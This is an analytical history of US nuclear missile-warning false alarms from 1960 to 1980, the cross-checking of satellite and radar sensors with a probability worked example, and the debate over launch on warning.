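The conference figures give little information about the kind of error behind the best-known alarms, because all 3,703 routine conferences began with something a sensor had picked up or with a change to a sensor. NORAD's spokesmen told the senators that a computer or communications fault might send out false data two or three times a year. This was an estimate, because nobody had kept records of such incidents before June 1980.

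### Seven false alarms in 17 years

After President Jimmy Carter visited the Pentagon's command center in January 1978, his defense secretary, Harold Brown, sent him written answers to the questions he had raised. According to the Department of Defense's *Questions Brought up at the Presidential Visit to the National Command Center* (1978), the United States had had seven false alarms since BMEWS began operating in 1960. Six of them were:

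| Date | System | Cause | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 5, 1960 | BMEWS | the moon | 3 |
| November 3, 1964 | BMEWS | computer software | 3 |
| March 30, 1966 | BMEWS | several satellites | 3 |
| March 18, 1975 | BMEWS | personnel error | 1 |
| August 28, 1976 | infrared satellites | launch of an American Polaris submarine missile | 3 |
| December 13, 1976 | infrared satellites | computer hardware | 1 |

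Level 3, the lowest, meant that the number of threat reports had reached a point it would rarely reach without an attack. The department calculated that false alarms at this level would occur less than once a year. Level 1 meant an almost certain attack. Its calculated rate of false alarms was less than one in 25 years, but two occurred within 21 months.

If the rate applied separately to each of the five warning systems, which had run for a total of about 36 years by 1978, one or two false alarms at level 1 would not have been surprising. But one of the two actual false alarms resulted from a person's mistake and the other from faulty hardware, and a calculated rate may not allow for either.

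NORAD's commander had rated his confidence in all seven warnings as "no", meaning he did not believe any of them. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, passed this on in a short summary. Brzezinski (1978) still concluded in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* that the country's command and warning arrangements were "not in the best shape", and Carter wrote that he agreed.

The count is so low because Brown included only alarms from the permanent missile-warning systems, which fed their reports automatically to displays in the national command centers. This excludes the false warnings of October 1962, which came by voice from hastily converted radars. It also excludes SAC's loss of contact with the radars in 1961 and the suspected jamming in 1967, because neither involved a report of missiles. Brown reported no false alarms "over the past five years" from the coastal radars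 that watched for submarine-launched missiles, although they had been operating since 1970.

Brown's entry for the 1960 moonrise alarm also conflicts with the Air Force's history, in which Ray describes the alarm as level five, then the highest. Brown lists it at the lowest level, on a scale that ran in the opposite direction. Somebody may have converted the old level wrongly, or the alarm may have been weaker than Ray believed.

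### The radar at Mount Hebo

At 4 a.m. on October 3, 1979, the Pentagon's command center telephoned Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, and connected him to a threat assessment conference. A radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, one of three on the West Coast, had reported a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles offshore. Later that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that it was "a very chilling experience" to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

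Odom wrote that, strictly, the Pentagon's duty officer should have started a wider call that included Brzezinski, Brown and the country's most senior general. The officer considered it but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The Tampa alarm in October 1962 had also ended only when the predicted impact time passed. Odom could have put the president on the line at once, but he thought the data would have been too uncertain for any confident decision.

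NORAD repeatedly said on the telephone that it had "high confidence in the system". This seems to contradict Brown's list, in which NORAD's commander had no confidence in any of the false warnings. The phrase may have meant only that the radar was working properly. Under the procedures of the time, a medium or high assessment of the threat itself would have immediately turned the call into a missile attack conference, which did not happen.

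Each retelling gave the cause of the alarm with more certainty. A few weeks earlier, another radar had reported a track with "high confidence" that turned out to be an object falling out of orbit, so it was natural to suspect something similar at Mount Hebo. But two days after the alarm, Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, reported that further investigation made this look less probable. The software was supposed to tell falling objects from missiles, and there was no sign of a malfunction. He thought the cause might never become clear.

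A year later Hart and Goldwater stated without qualification that the radar had picked up a rocket body close to falling out of orbit. The National Security Archive also calls it a space object in a 2022 caption. Investigators may have found better evidence after Odom wrote, but neither account mentions any.

The next threat assessment conference concerned real missiles. On the evening of March 14, 1980, Washington time, the Soviet Union launched submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands, in the northwestern Pacific, for troop training. The computer's threat fan for one of them, the area where it might land, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980), SAC changed its readiness two minutes before the conference began, and the president's emergency command plane started to roll as it began. The conference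 ended five minutes later, once officers knew the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

Official accounts disagree even about these well-documented events. Odom mentions two missiles, while Hart and Goldwater mention four. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, lists the March launches correctly but then attributes that alert to the Mount Hebo radar. It also counts five threat assessment conferences, because it includes the repeat of the computer fault on June 6, 1980. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written that day, puts the alert below the level of a threat assessment conference. The memorandum is probably right, since Hart and Goldwater also leave June 6 off their list of conferences.

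### What officials have released since

The Pentagon has published no comparable series of counts for the years since the mid-1980s. According to the National Security Archive, Bruce Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning system failures had continued after 1980 without triggering alert measures. Most of the information released since then concerns the same few years. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) announced a set of records on threat assessment conferences from 1977 to 1980, all from Carter's presidential library.

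These releases show that the earlier public record was incomplete. In June 1980 newspapers reported two false alerts from NORAD's computers, but Brown told Carter about three, all from the same component, in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The first, on May 28, lasted six seconds, and the staff immediately recognized it as false and did nothing. The public learned of it only in 2012. Brown also admitted that programmers had changed the software after the June 3 alert so that it would recognize the same error, but that it did not immediately do so on June 6.

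On June 13, 1980, the Joint Staff held a conference call to make sure that all commands understood the new procedures for responding to a missile warning. In January 2025, an appeals panel declassified the Department of Defense memorandum describing the call, *False Missile Alerts* (1980), but the passage setting out what the commands had to do is still blacked out.

### Who made the lists, and what they left out

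People outside government have compiled their own lists because official counts are lacking. The most influential early one is Alan Phillips's list of 20 mishaps, published by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation. Phillips campaigned for the abolition of nuclear weapons, and he included events that one could easily imagine escalating to nuclear war if people had been less careful or something else had gone wrong at the same time.

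This test is much broader than Brown's. By a rough count, nine of Phillips's 20 entries concern missile-warning sensors, computers or communication lines. Another four concern other false signals, such as the bear at Duluth and a klaxon that mechanics accidentally set off at a Michigan bomber base in October 1973. The remaining seven do not involve a false warning to American forces. They include a B-52 that strayed toward Soviet airspace in August 1962 and the British bomber force raising its readiness without the prime minister's approval.

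Phillips also took eleven of his 20 entries from August to October 1962. The Cuban missile crisis was unusually dangerous, but Sagan, Phillips's preferred source, had also studied the logs from that period. Nobody outside government has examined the rest of the 1960s as closely.

Between 1960 and 1978, the period Brown covered, the two lists have almost nothing in common. Phillips mentions the moon only in passing and omits the other five alarms in the table, including both alarms at the highest level. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If few do, the lake holds many more fish than anyone has caught. The same reasoning suggests that neither list is close to complete, although it applies imperfectly here because Brown and Phillips were looking for different things.

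Later compilers also used different rules for what to include. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a fact sheet from the Union of Concerned Scientists, combines false alarms with accidents and mishandled weapons. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* (2014) has 13 cases, including crises in which leaders might have used nuclear weapons deliberately. Both organizations argued that the risk was higher than most people assumed, so they had reason to collect alarming cases. The closest equivalent for Soviet and Russian incidents is Podvig's 2025 survey, which is much more skeptical.

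Shared details can show that one list copied from another. Phillips's entry for 1961 has three details that are missing from Fryklund's newspaper report: the overheated motor, the third radar site (Fylingdales, which was not yet operating) and the B-52 that confirmed by radio that there had been no attack. Mental Floss includes the motor and Fylingdales, and the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung includes Fylingdales and the B-52. Neither can count as independent confirmation of Phillips, because they are unlikely to have made the Fylingdales error separately.

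Accounts of the bomb alarms during the November 1965 power failure differ, which makes it harder to tell which is closer to the truth. Phillips writes that two alarms in different cities wrongly showed red and that the Office of Emergency Planning went on full alert. He seems to place both alarms in the area without power, but Chiles puts them in Arizona and South Carolina, far from the blackout. If Chiles is right, the power failure would have looked less like an effect of the two apparent explosions.

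### A telephone call with the wrong date

The alarm of November 9, 1979, appears in most of the lists. Software simulating a Soviet attack fed into NORAD's live displays, which, according to the National Security Archive, showed 1,400 missiles. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. In a memorandum attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Brown told Carter that SAC and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies within 60 seconds and that officers had proved the warning false in less than six minutes. He added that nobody had raised the alert level of any American nuclear forces.

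Later accounts are more dramatic. Phillips writes that officers made "emergency preparations for retaliation" during those six minutes. According to Forden and colleagues, the satellites showed no launches and so "accidental global nuclear war was averted". UPI (2019) quotes an unnamed scientist at a congressional research office as saying that the military's computer network "came damn close" to taking the country to war. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but none of these accounts describes an order to nuclear forces that would contradict him.

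The best-known story about the November alarm is one that Brzezinski told the former CIA director Robert Gates, who retold it in a memoir. Odom woke Brzezinski with a telephone call at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, and later called again to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 9, 1979.

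That date is probably wrong. Phillips puts the beginning of the November alarm at 8:50 a.m., which would be 10:50 in Washington if he used Colorado time. He also notes that a US senator, Charles Percy, was at NORAD's headquarters, where a visitor is much more likely in the morning than in the middle of the night. (If 8:50 were Greenwich time, it would have been 3:50 a.m. in Washington and Gates's account would fit, but then Percy was there before two in the morning.)

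The call fits June 3, 1980, much better. SAC's display first showed missiles that day at 2:26 a.m. Washington time. The faulty circuit, which replaced zeros with 2s, could easily have produced the figure 2,200. The Archive's 2020 release also quotes Odom as writing on June 3 that he had monitored the call the previous night and found it "eerie".

If the call took place in June 1980, Brzezinski's experience is compatible with Hart and Goldwater's finding that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were false. The posts could have known this before the White House did. But Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, and the figures may have changed in the retelling.

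### A disputed launch order on Okinawa

Some entries may describe events that never happened. In 2015 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published the story of John Bordne, who had served with an Air Force nuclear cruise missile unit on Okinawa. According to Bordne, the crews received a coded order to launch during the Cuban missile crisis. Captain William Bassett, the senior officer at his site, refused to carry it out until he had checked it, partly because the forces were not at the highest alert level and most of the targets were outside the Soviet Union. Bordne said the order turned out to be a mistake.

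Other veterans of the unit then told the military newspaper *Stars and Stripes* that the incident had not happened and could not have happened as Bordne described. Bassett had died, and no public document from the time confirms the order. Bordne's account is specific, and crews might have kept such an incident secret for decades. But if a launch order had gone to several crews, other people should remember it. A careful compiler would label the story as disputed or leave it out until a document confirms it.

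### Luck and safeguards

Analysts who accept the same events disagree about what they prove. The French strategic analyst Bruno Tertrais reviewed the known crises and incidents in 2017 and concluded that the safeguards had worked and that none had come as close to nuclear war as people often claim. Brown had taken a similar view of the November 1979 alarm, telling Carter that the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". A contributor to the defense website Warrior Maven reported having met nobody, in nearly 40 years of seminars on nuclear weapons, who knew of a president being asked during a warning conference to consider a nuclear strike.

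NORAD's officers dealt with 147 possible threats in 18 months, and only four led to a threat assessment conference. Unofficial lists rarely include the alarms that officers dismissed easily, so anyone who reads only those lists will think the warning system was worse than it was.

Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote *Too Close for Comfort*, argues that some crises ended well because of circumstances that nobody controlled, and that people who know only the surviving records become too confident that leaders could control the next one. In November 1979, Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about handling them disturbed him. Sagan argues that the 1979 and 1980 alerts could have been much more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

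The conference figures allow an estimate of how likely such a coincidence was. In the first half of 1980 the sensors gave rise to 69 conferences on possible threats in 182 days. If these occurred at random, a half-hour computer fault like the one on June 3 had about a 1 in 130 chance of overlapping with the start of one, and about a 1 in 5 chance of overlapping with a routine conference. In June 1980 the officers could compare the false data with blank sensor displays. If those displays had shown a real Soviet launch, the officers would have needed longer to recognize the error, though the number of missiles would probably still not have matched.

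Phillips estimated the total danger by supposing that each of his 20 incidents had a 1 in 100 chance of leading to disaster. The chance of surviving all of them would then be 0.99 to the 20th power, or 82 percent. He acknowledges that the 1 in 100 is a guess, and several of the incidents had no clear path to a launch. At 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving all 20 would be 99.8 percent.

The absence of a nuclear war rules out only very high risks. Even if each of the 20 incidents had carried a 1 in 7 chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 5 percent chance of surviving them all. The list also cannot be an unbiased sample, because if one of the incidents had ended in a large nuclear war, there might be nobody left to compile it.

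Published lists understate how often the system failed, because officials concealed the six-second error of May 1980 for 32 years and did not keep records of earlier computer faults. The lists also overstate how close a typical failure came to war, because writers choose the most frightening cases and sometimes embellish them.

Wright points out that some surprises like the 1960 moonrise may be too rare to have occurred yet. Engineers can fix a fault after it has caused an alarm, as they did after the moonrise, so a long record without disaster is good evidence about known faults but weaker evidence about unknown ones. NORAD's records of computer faults since June 1980 would show how often new kinds still appear, but they are not public.

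## Confirmation by independent sensors in design rules and probability

In November 1979 and June 1980, displays at American command posts showed missiles that did not exist. Officers dismissed both warnings largely because the satellites and radars showed nothing. American designers had built the system to allow that comparison, following a rule called dual phenomenology, under which two sensors that rely on different physical effects should confirm an attack warning. How well the rule prevents false alarms depends on how often a single cause can mislead both sensors.

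### A flame and an echo

Hart and Goldwater describe what would have happened if the Soviet Union had attacked in 1980. Infrared satellites would have detected the burning motors shortly after launch. The Pave Paws radars on the coasts would have detected the submarine missiles within minutes, and BMEWS would have detected the ICBMs several minutes later. The PARCS radar would have seen the ICBMs near the end of their flight. The senators call this arrangement a "fundamental and critical design feature" and an important cross-check on ambiguous data.

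Checking infrared satellites against radar works because different things cause false alarms in each. The moon, satellites and falling rocket bodies have all caused false alarms on radar, but they have no burning motor for an infrared satellite to detect. Sunlight reflected from high clouds probably caused a Soviet satellite's false alarm in 1983, but clouds do not climb into space and cross a radar's beam. To trigger both sensors, an object has to burn like a missile and then fly like one, and very little except a rocket does.

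### From one radar's checks to two kinds of sensor

At first, BMEWS could check its warnings only with its own two radar fans, its impact predictions and, later, its tracking radars. All three checks used echoes received at the same site, so jamming or a faulty receiver could have made them all unreliable at once.

The Air Force added other sensors mainly because an attacker could go around BMEWS. Wainstein and colleagues describe attacks by submarine-launched missiles, long-range missiles on unusual paths, and a Soviet weapon tested in the late 1960s that traveled partway around the Earth in a low orbit. That weapon could have crossed a BMEWS fan as little as five to seven minutes before impact.

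One answer was the 440-L system, which relied on a different physical effect. Transmitters in the Far East sent short-wave signals that bounced between the ground and the ionosphere, the electrically charged upper atmosphere, until they reached receivers in Europe. A missile climbing through the ionosphere with its engines burning disturbed the signals. In 1966 and 1967 the system detected 198 of 210 Soviet ICBM test launches (94 percent), usually within five to seven minutes. It went into service in 1968 and was retired in 1974.

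The infrared satellites, the first of which became operational in 1971, had a stronger case. They would lengthen the warning of an ICBM attack from about 15 minutes to perhaps 27 and also cover submarine-launched missiles. Supporters also argued that they would make the other sensors more credible by supplying "correlative evidence, confirmatory or not". But Wainstein and colleagues write that the satellites' main attraction, ahead of protection against false alarms, was a better picture of an attack's size and targets, which a president would need in order to choose among several war plans.

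Wainstein and colleagues found that around 1970 nobody was effectively correlating the output of the separate warning systems, so decision-makers could not rely on them for a single picture of an attack. According to the National Security Archive, NORAD began to network the systems in 1972. In 1980 Hart and Goldwater described dual phenomenology as a long-established feature, although NORAD had been able to practice it properly for less than a decade.

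### Requirement or practice

The public documents describe dual phenomenology as a design standard and a usual practice in assessing warnings. Neither Hart and Goldwater's report nor the published parts of the 2011 Strategic Command instruction require it before the president can order a launch.

The instruction, as Hayes describes it, uses dual phenomenology to measure how good the warning system is. It defines strategic warning coverage as the ability to detect ICBM and submarine launches with both infrared and radar. Each kind of sensor is rated green if it covers at least 75 percent of the threatened area, yellow if it covers from 25 to just under 75 percent, and red if it covers less. If infrared misses one quarter of the area and radar misses a different quarter, both are rated green even though half of the area is covered by only one of them. The instruction also lets a single sensor's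 operator notify the command centers of something that resembles a missile. Hayes cautions that a newer version may have replaced the instruction.

Commanders could therefore take reversible precautions on a report from one sensor. In October 1979 the radar at Mount Hebo alone triggered a threat assessment conference. In June 1980 SAC's crews started their engines because of one faulty display, which Hart and Goldwater considered prudent, since a bomber that waits for confirmation may not escape. The senators wrote that the next step, the missile attack conference with the president, followed only "if the threat persists".

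This practice can weaken under pressure. In the National Security Archive's summary, Bruce Blair argues that planners weakened the safeguard of confirming an attack first when they adopted an option in the late 1970s to launch missiles while under attack. The 2011 instruction contains a smaller example for regional missile warning. Operators must take two separate actions to release a report in peacetime, but the site's commander may drop the second action in a crisis. Hayes also objects that the instruction repeatedly demands "unambiguous" information, although real warning data are usually degraded. An officer who expects unambiguous data may be less prepared when the two sensors disagree.

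### What a second sensor is worth

A simple calculation with illustrative inputs shows how much confirmation can add and how easily it can lose its value. Suppose the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, each sensor detects a real attack 99 percent of the time, and each gives one false alarm a year, or 0.00274 a day.

Bayes' rule gives the chance that one alarm means an attack. It divides the probability of a true alarm by the probability of any alarm:

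0.99 × 0.00001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.00274) = 0.0036, or about 0.4 percent.

The result is low because false alarms, at one a year, are far more common than attacks, at one every 274 years. The sensor's 99 percent detection rate has little effect on the result.

In 100 million such days, there would be 1,000 attacks. The first sensor would detect 990 of them and give about 274,000 false alarms. The second sensor would also detect about 980 of those 990 attacks. If its errors are independent of the first sensor's, the chance that it gives a false alarm in the 10 minutes after one from the first sensor is 10 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 1 in 53,000. It would therefore confirm only about five of the 274,000 false alarms.

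| What the officers have | Real attacks | False alarms | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| An alarm from one sensor | 990 | 274,000 | 0.4% |
| Confirmation by an independent sensor within 10 minutes | 980 | 5 | just over 99% |
| The same, if 1 percent of false alarms fool both sensors | 980 | 2,745 | 26% |
| No report from a second sensor that should have seen the missile | 10 | 274,000 | 0.004% |

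In the third row, 1 percent of the 274,000 false alarms, or 2,740, have causes that fool both sensors. They outnumber the accidental coincidences by more than 500 to one, so they almost entirely determine the result. Adding a third sensor that the same causes could fool would leave the chance of attack at about 26 percent. Raising it back to 90 percent would require that no more than about 1 false alarm in 2,600 could fool both sensors.

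Nobody can verify such a rate from experience. It would take about 300 false alarms without a shared error to be reasonably confident that the rate of shared errors was below 1 percent, and the public record contains only a few from the years when the United States had both kinds of sensor.

The false alarm rate also matters because accidental coincidences increase with its square. If each sensor gave two false alarms a week, which is about how often NORAD's officers conferred on possible threats in 1979 and 1980, even a fully independent confirmation would mean an attack only about 2 percent of the time. Real officers do better because they accept a second alarm only if the radar track starts from the place where the satellite saw a launch, and at the right time.

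The chance of attack is the least certain input. In a crisis, someone might reasonably put it at 1 in 1,000 on a given day. One unconfirmed alarm would then mean an attack about 27 percent of the time, roughly as often as a confirmed alarm on an ordinary day with imperfectly independent sensors. A confirmed alarm would mean an attack about 97 percent of the time, even with the 1 percent of shared errors. The sensors would be no more accurate, but officers would have much more reason to believe them, even when a shared error had caused both alarms.

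The calculation also assumes that false alarms occur at random at a steady average rate, a pattern called a Poisson process. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) use such processes in their model of inadvertent nuclear war. Real faults often come in clusters. In 1980 a bad circuit at NORAD caused three false alerts in ten days. After the first, the yearly average would have badly underestimated the chance of another.

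### How two sensors become one

For this calculation, two sensors are independent if a false alarm from one does not make a false alarm from the other more likely. Sensors with different designs, thousands of miles apart, can still be dependent.

The most obvious way to lose independence is to share a communication link, as SAC did in 1961 when its backup lines all met at one point. A subtler problem is that one report can arrive by two routes. The 2011 instruction describes a system that sends the same sensor message over a fast line and a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack. The receiving computer must delete the duplicate, or one satellite's report could look like two. The instruction also uses the term "double release" for the error of reporting one missile under two track numbers.

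Command posts that share computers can all show an attack that no sensor has detected. In November 1979 the simulated attack appeared at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon at the same time, so their agreement was no stronger evidence than a report from one of them. The Air Force responded by building a test center whose computers were electrically and physically separate from NORAD's, and it began operating in September 1980. This was probably the most useful repair, because it kept tests from reaching the live displays.

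SAC's direct line from the satellites, which helped to expose the computer error of June 1980, could not have exposed a satellite's own mistake, because SAC and NORAD would both have displayed it. A second satellite watching from a different angle, which the 2011 instruction calls "stereo" coverage, helps to identify reflections. But both satellites measure heat, so a real heat source, such as a large fire, would appear hot to both.

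Even sensors that use different physical effects can share a weakness. BMEWS and 440-L both depended on radio, so a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere or solar flares like those of May 1967 could have disrupted both. The infrared satellites gave better protection because they detected missiles without radio, although they still needed radio links to send data to the ground.

Real rockets are the hardest case, because confirmation makes officers surer that a missile is in flight but cannot establish that anyone is attacking. When the Soviet Union launched submarine missiles for training in March 1980, and when Norway launched its research rocket in 1995, both the flame and the radar echo were real. To judge whether such a launch is an attack, officers have to rely on the trajectory, the number of missiles and advance notice. The 2011 instruction sorts domestic and cooperative launches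 into three types for this purpose. The third type is research rockets, whose detection is "not expected but possible".

Real launches are also common. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles on an uneventful shift at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, which processes the satellites' data, and hundreds a day during recent wars. If even a small share of these looked threatening in both satellite and radar data, shared errors would be much more frequent than a count of broken equipment would suggest.

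### Late radars and missing ones

According to Wainstein and colleagues, a satellite could give up to 27 minutes' warning of an ICBM and the BMEWS radars about 15, so waiting for radar confirmation took roughly 12 minutes of a 30-minute flight. This is close to the 10 minutes in the example, and the slightly longer window would hardly change the probabilities.

A missile launched from a submarine near the coast leaves less time for confirmation. Before Pave Paws, the United States watched for submarine missiles with eight converted air-defense radars, which had a range of about 750 nautical miles out to sea and gave three to seven minutes' warning. By the time one of these radars confirmed a satellite's report, the missile might have been about to land. Hart and Goldwater also expected submarine missiles to destroy much of the ground-based warning system early in an attack, so the radar needed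 for confirmation might already have been destroyed.

This makes a missing report hard to interpret. If a working radar is looking in the right place and sees nothing, the chance of attack falls to about 1 in 28,000, as the table's last row shows. If the radar is broken, destroyed or pointing elsewhere, the chance stays at 0.4 percent. Officers therefore need to know whether the second sensor is working and where it is pointing, as well as what it reports. The 2011 instruction requires regional warning units to immediately report any outage that lasts, or might last, more than two minutes.

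Hypersonic gliders further weaken the radar's part of the rule. A rocket accelerates the glider and releases it, and the glider then flies through the upper atmosphere. Satellites can still detect the rocket's flame, but the curve of the Earth hides a low glider from ground radars for most of its flight. By a rough calculation, a ground radar can detect an object 50 kilometers up only within about 800 kilometers, a distance that a glider moving at five kilometers a second covers in under three minutes. Because the glider can turn, a computer also cannot predict where it will land by fitting an arc to its path.

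L3Harris' *The Emerging Threat* goes further and presents advanced satellites as the only way to identify and track such weapons. L3Harris makes infrared sensors for those satellites, so it has an interest in the claim, and the calculation suggests that radars would still detect a glider, but late. The company describes an American network in four kinds of orbit, ranging from about 22,300 miles high down to low orbits, where sensors can detect fainter heat. This network would improve tracking by giving several views of a glider, but all of them would be infrared, so it would not restore confirmation by a sensor that relies on a different physical effect.

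### The sensors in 2025 and 2026

The United States has retired the satellites that made dual phenomenology possible. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reports that the last two Defense Support Program satellites took part in an exercise in early September 2026, and the Space Force then moved them to a graveyard orbit. The program launched 23 satellites between 1970 and 2007.

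Their successor, the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), had six satellites in geostationary orbit in November 2024, according to Reuters' *Explainer-How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024). In June 2025 the first launch of the next generation slipped to 2026, according to Albon's *Space Force's first next-gen missile warning launch pushed to 2026* (2025), and in October 2026 the Space Force was still preparing to bring the new system into service.

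For now, American infrared warning therefore depends more heavily on one family of satellites, and no older, differently built sensor remains to expose a flaw in their design. The loss of independence is smaller than it looks, because in 2011 both generations already sent their data to the same control station at Buckley. That station had a backup, and distributed relay stations, some built to survive an attack, fed the network.

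The radars have changed less. The 2011 instruction lists PARCS and five large early-warning radar sites, at Clear, Cape Cod, Thule, Fylingdales and Beale Air Force Base in California. The radars at Thule, Fylingdales and Beale also supply tracking data for missile defense. The three original BMEWS sites, Clear, Thule and Fylingdales, all have newer radars now.

Russia also has both infrared warning satellites and large ground radars, but perhaps four of its satellites work and its southern radars may be damaged, so it may not be able to check one kind of sensor against the other in every direction. China has both kinds too but publishes very little about them. Outsiders do not know how much of the sky both cover or whether Chinese commanders would wait for confirmation from both.

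## Launch on warning and the time left to decide in policy documents and risk models

Waiting for a second sensor takes minutes that forces on the ground may not have. Bombers and silo-based missiles must either leave before the warheads land or survive the attack where they are. Because bombers can turn back and missiles cannot, the harm from a false alarm depends largely on which forces respond and how early.

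### Bombers that could turn back

In the early 1960s, SAC could get 14 percent of its alert bombers into the air within 8 minutes at its normal readiness level (DEFCON 4), according to Wainstein and colleagues. At DEFCON 2, the level it reached during the Cuban missile crisis, it could launch 43 percent in that time. The whole alert force needed at least 11 minutes to take off, with up to 200 aircraft leaving in the busiest minute. A commander who spent slightly too long checking a warning could therefore have lost most of the alert bombers.

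Positive Control, a system President Eisenhower approved in 1958, allowed SAC to launch bombers on doubtful evidence. The bombers would fly to holding points in the Arctic, not far from Soviet territory, and circle there until they received orders to attack or return (Burr 2001, *Launch on Warning*).

Some officials at first expected missiles to make warning less important, because a missile in a hardened silo or a submarine could survive an attack and launch afterwards. But the new Minuteman ICBMs could also launch very quickly. In October 1962 Air Force Secretary Eugene Zuckert told President Kennedy that once the first 20 were on normal alert, crews could launch them all in 30 seconds.

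### The American debate, 1959 to 1979

In June 1959 Jerome Wiesner, a scientist advising Eisenhower, pointed out that sensors able to detect a Soviet launch would give the United States time to fire its missiles before Soviet missiles destroyed them. A year later the planning board of the National Security Council doubted that American doctrine would allow anyone to launch "irrecallable" missiles based on a warning system alone. The board first wanted reports of actual explosions from the Bomb Alarm System. The moonrise set off the false alarm at Thule less than three months later.

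Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, assured a senator on November 3, 1961, that 15 minutes' warning was enough to assess an attack, consult the president, and launch all the alert bombers and some of the Atlas missiles. Burr doubts that crews could have readied the cumbersome Atlas so fast. Later that month SAC lost all contact with the warning radars. Yet a witness recalled McNamara furiously telling an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he was secretary, even if that meant building 10,000 Minutemen. Both accounts could be accurate, since he could have been able to launch on warning but unwilling to do it.

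Pressure for launch on warning grew when Soviet missiles began to threaten the silos. In 1968, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2019), SAC's planners worried about a "pindown" attack, in which submarine missiles would explode above the Minuteman fields and keep the missiles there from getting out. The planners thought launching on warning was the best military answer but politically unacceptable. In 1970 Paul Nitze, a veteran official on the American arms control delegation, saw three ways to deal with vulnerable silos: acquire the ability to strike first, launch on warning, or move the missiles to submarines. He called launching on warning "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis but thought the country might be forced into it.

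Supporters of launch on warning mostly argued that it would help deter a Soviet attack. Harold Brown, who later became Carter's defense secretary, wrote in 1970 that the ability to launch on warning would make attacking the silos unattractive to the Soviets, even if the United States never adopted launch on warning as doctrine. In 1975 Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, saw no disadvantage in having the United States "appear irrational to the Soviets in this regard". On this view, Soviet uncertainty was enough to deter an attack, so the government did not have to decide in advance what it would do.

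Opponents of launch on warning questioned how reliable the warning would be. A 1969 White House paper, written to help Henry Kissinger argue against the policy in public, noted that half the initial reports from over-the-horizon radar were false. It estimated that the new infrared satellites would produce perhaps one false alarm a year. In 1970 Gerard Smith, the chief American arms control negotiator, asked his Soviet counterparts whether governments should fire missiles on a "possibly fallible reading" of warning signals. General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer at the talks, told an American general that "as a military man" he should know the answer. Ogarkov evidently assumed that the Americans already planned to launch on warning.

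The most thorough criticism of launch on warning came from Pentagon analysts in 1978. They accepted that it might strengthen deterrence but rejected it as a way of keeping the ICBM force effective. They argued that the president and every possible successor would have to know the warning system thoroughly, and that authority would have to pass to a successor within minutes if communications with the president failed. A president could decide in a few minutes, they wrote, but "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

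The option entered the American war plan on October 1, 1979, two days before the false alarm at Mount Hebo and less than six weeks before the simulated attack appeared on NORAD's displays. Odom asked Brzezinski that fall to have it removed. He argued that the warning system could not reliably tell whether the ICBMs were under attack, that the missiles would hit mainly empty Soviet silos, and that their explosions could destroy American warheads arriving in a follow-up strike. The satellites helped expose the November alarm, but Odom was worried about a harder task, recognizing the target of a real attack in time to respond.

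Officials called launch on warning "launch under attack", which the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined as a launch after warning of an attack but before the first impact. Carter's 1980 directive on nuclear strategy kept it as a planned option without making it policy. Reagan's directive ruled out relying on it in an "irrevocable manner" but sought to leave Soviet planners uncertain about the American response. A mid-1981 Pentagon study rated the prospects for a successful launch as poor, both in a surprise attack and in an attack on forces already at high alert. In one scenario, attacks on the command system came only 3.5 minutes after the launch of the first submarine missile.

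### Thirty minutes and twelve minutes

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis on the warning system by US Navy lieutenant Barbara Marsh, gives the clearest public breakdown of those minutes. It follows an attack from launch to impact. The times in the table are minutes after launch, except in the last row.

| Step | ICBM, 30-minute flight | SLBM, 12-minute flight |
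|---|---|---|
| A satellite sends a quick first report | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A fuller report gives the launch point and direction | 2 | 2 |
| Computers label the launch a threat | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| A radar confirms it | 5.5 to 9.5 | 5.5 to 9.5 |
| NORAD's commander gives an assessment | 6 to 10 | 6 to 10 |
| Last moment for a launch order | 24 to 27 | 6 to 9 |
| Minutes left for the president | 14 to 21 | 0 to 3 |

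The latest time to order a launch depends on how long crews take to carry out the order. Marsh allows 3 minutes if everything goes well and 6 if people are shocked or confused.

Marsh's estimate of 14 to 21 minutes for the president is generous, because it allows little time for reaching and briefing him. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes the present procedure. The Pentagon's command center calls the White House Military Office, which finds the president and connects him to a secure line. Meanwhile, aides may be moving him to a bunker or an aircraft. The head of Strategic Command briefs him on his options, and if he wants to discuss a strike, the Pentagon opens a separate conference. If all this took 5 to 10 minutes, the president would have 4 to 16 minutes left.

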